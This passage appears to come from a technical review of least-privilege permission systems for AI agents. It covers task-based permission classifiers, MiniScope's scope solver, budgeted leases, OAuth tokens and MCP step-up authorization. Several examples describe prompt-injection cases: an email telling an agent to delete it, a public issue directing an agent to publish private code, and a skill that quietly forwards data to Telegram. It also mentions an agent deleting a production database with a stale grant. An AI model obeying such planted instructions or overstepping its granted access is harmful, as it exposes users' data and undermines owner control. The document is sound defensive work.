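| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and on average at least 90% of each permission's grants had to be necessary. No setting met both requirements. When Noyan required an estimate of 0.8 for every permission, 94% of RoBERTa's grants were necessary, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

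In the paper's main result, the full system removed 84.4% of the permissions, weighted by risk, compared with 27.9% for the role limits alone. The baseline is an agent with all 15 permissions, and the figure also counts needed permissions that the system removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Still, the gap supports choosing permissions by task, since most of a department's permissions are irrelevant to any one request.

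The policy rules made no difference when the classifier worked. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. All but one of the 57 blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. The rules blocked these tasks because the department's maximum set contained both permissions. Checking the pair only when the agent tries to use the second permission should avoid this, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

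Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the excess grants at the recommended setting. Separate permissions for sensitive and ordinary records would give the classifier a safer option. Without them, it can grant too much access even when it interprets the request perfectly.

The classifier chooses permissions before the agent reads any outside material, so an instruction the agent finds later can't add more. But if an attacker influences the task description, the classifier will grant whatever that description seems to require. All 600 requests were legitimate, so the test doesn't measure this risk. For unclear requests, the system has confidence thresholds but no step for asking what the user meant.

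*Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives more detailed permissions from the task text, covering even the arguments of each call. It reports that its method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call in its tests. Surapani and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach: the text can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt can contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

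Software can also test whether a task needs an action by removing the action and running the task again. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent skills, which package instructions and code for a particular job. It treats an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorize it or if the task still succeeds without it. One skill was supposed to show the user a graph of their working hours, but also sent the report to an outside Telegram account. The method found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. It requires trial runs, so it is better suited to checking a skill before publication than to handling an urgent request.

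### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan instead of the user's words. The agent begins with no permissions and submits a list of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows all of them:

minimize Σ *cost(v)* · *x(v)*

Here *x(v)* is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. Each planned call needs at least one chosen scope that allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of API methods it allows.

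Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose a plan has two calls, A and B:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Allows call A | Allows call B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | Yes | No |
| Second | 4 | No | Yes |
| Third | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The narrowest scopes for A and B have a combined weight of 8, while the third scope allows both calls and has a weight of 5. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one scope that could authorize them.

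After finding the set of scopes, MiniScope asks the user to approve any new ones once, for the session, or permanently. It checks each call against the approved scopes and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added only 1–6% to running time. The researchers also asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT-5 and two other commercial models matched MiniScope's choice 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. This is good evidence that a solver handles the calculation better than these models did, although the comparison used MiniScope's own definition of cost to determine the best answer.

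The solver also found excess permissions in existing products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered features for reading mail, but it requested scopes that also allowed changing and deleting it. The scopes covered 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough.

The number of methods a scope allows doesn't always reflect its risk. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One suitable scope allows 286 methods, some of which can change data. Another is read-only but allows 565 methods across more services. The first scores better on MiniScope's measure, but a company worried about damage to its data may prefer the second.

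The smallest set of permissions for a plan may also be too large for the task if the plan is wrong. In one of MiniScope's examples, a user asks an agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterward. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete mail. The user refuses, and the task stops. This safeguard depends on the user noticing "delete" in a request that also includes something they want. If the email had instead contained an instruction to send the reply to a stranger, an approved permission to send mail would have allowed it.

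In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required approval for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. This is less often than if each method needed separate approval, but the prompts could still tire users.

### Authority that grows and shrinks

Elastic least privilege starts the agent with a small baseline of permissions and lets it request more as it learns what the task involves, within limits the owner has set. Each extra permission is a lease that expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent's planner can check how much of the budget each lease uses and return leases it no longer needs.

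In the GitHub example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The price also rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of untrusted input, private data and a way to change or send something outside:

*cost per minute* = *s* × *total weight of the extra permissions*

The multiplier *s* is 1.5 if one of the three is present and 3 if two are. The system refuses any permission that would result in all three being present, whatever the budget.

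Suppose the user asks the agent to fix a build in a public repository. The agent can already read public issues, which count as untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units. A small addition for repeated requests raises this to 14.

| Time | What the agent holds | Cost per minute | Total |
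|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 minutes | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| Next 6 minutes | Read and write | 14 | 84 |

The agent returns both permissions after 12 minutes, having used 93 units. If it had requested both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

In the same example, an attacker uses a public issue to instruct the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories, and the amount of budget used for each one rises rapidly. The system refuses the agent's attempt to publish through a public repository because that would complete the dangerous combination. The budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the system combines the remaining requests into one question to the owner about 22 private repositories. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all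 eight leases.

The agent still had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The refusal to publish would continue after the leases end, because the agent may remember the code. The refusal also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

This approach handles unclear tasks well in principle, since the agent can investigate before asking for write access. But the example is a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the design, and the paper reports no measured results. Nobody has tested whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. Even if agents didn't, the limits would still apply as long as they had no other usable credentials.

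### Turning a grant into a token

A computed permission has no effect until an enforcement point checks it. Many services use OAuth for this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists three extensions that can make its tokens more precise:

| Extension | What it can express |
|---|---|
| Resource indicator | Which server should accept the token |
| Token exchange | Who is acting for whom, when one token replaces another |
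| Rich Authorization Request | Structured details of the permission |

For the build, a structured request could specify the repository, the branch and write access. The service has to interpret and enforce those details, so the request format alone won't add finer permissions to an API that supports only coarse ones.

GitHub already supports part of this. A GitHub App can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A program that has worked out what the build task needs could therefore request a token for the task's repository alone. Elastic least privilege would limit write access to 20 minutes, so it would also need a way to revoke the token early or a proxy that stops accepting it.

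A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. Silverlock also recommends tying the token to a secret key held by the agent's runtime, so that a copied token won't work by itself. The standard method protects the address and type of a web request but not its contents, so the runtime or the tool still has to check the arguments.

### Asking for more scope during a task

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent can obtain more scope while it works, which it calls step-up authorization. For an agent that can read files but now has to change one, it works like this:

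1. The agent's client calls the tool with its current token.
2. The server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error and names the missing scope, such as `files:write`.
3. The client combines this with the scopes it requested earlier and asks for a new token covering all of them.
4. If the authorization server grants the request, usually after asking the user, the client tries the call again.

Servers should name every scope the operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. Combining the old and new scopes keeps earlier work from failing, but it also lets authority build up. If the GitHub assistant gains write access to fix a build and then goes back to summarizing issues with the same token, it can still write. A client could avoid this by starting each task with a new, narrow token. Silverlock would also prevent step-up from exceeding the limits set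 at the start of the task.

The client's first request can already be too broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless developer could include every scope the server supports.

Step-up also doesn't check whether the user is still there. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, so the deletion goes ahead. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a fresh confirmation from a person first.

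Software support has lagged behind the rules. In February, a Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that they had to log out of the coding tool completely to approve another scope. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes problems with an official example client, though newer versions may have fixed them. As with Railway's tokens, such failures give people a reason to start with broad access.

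The rules don't cover every MCP server either. Authorization is optional, and local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer should take credentials from their environment instead. An agent with a limited remote token may therefore also have a local tool that uses a much broader one.

### When a subscription should end

A subscription can outlast its task, so it needs its own end time. In the bedroom example, that would be 07:00, or earlier if the user cancels the task or withdraws the permission.

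The server could record the end time when it accepts the subscription and check permission before each update, as RFC 8341 requires for notifications. In Silverlock's design, enforcement points close or reauthorize persistent connections when a task loses permissions. Either method would work even if the agent crashed before cancelling the subscription. The server should also tell the agent that the subscription has ended, or the agent could mistake the lack of updates for a stable temperature.

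Short leases are awkward for long tasks. An example in Elastic least privilege limits a read lease to 60 minutes, so an agent watching the bedroom from 22:00 to 07:00 would need nine consecutive leases. The user shouldn't have to wake up to approve them. If the user has already agreed to the whole night, software can renew the lease automatically until 07:00.

Some requests have no obvious end, such as "tell me whenever someone unlocks the back door". The user could choose an end date, such as the last day of a holiday, or the system could ask every few months whether they still want the alerts. If it asked every day, people would soon approve without reading.

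When each update starts a new agent run, the subscription has to outlast the runs, but each run's other permissions can end with it. Silverlock treats each event as a new task with its own limits. A run that starts when someone unlocks the door could receive permission to send the user one message, and lose it after sending. The subscription would stay open for later events until the date the user chose.
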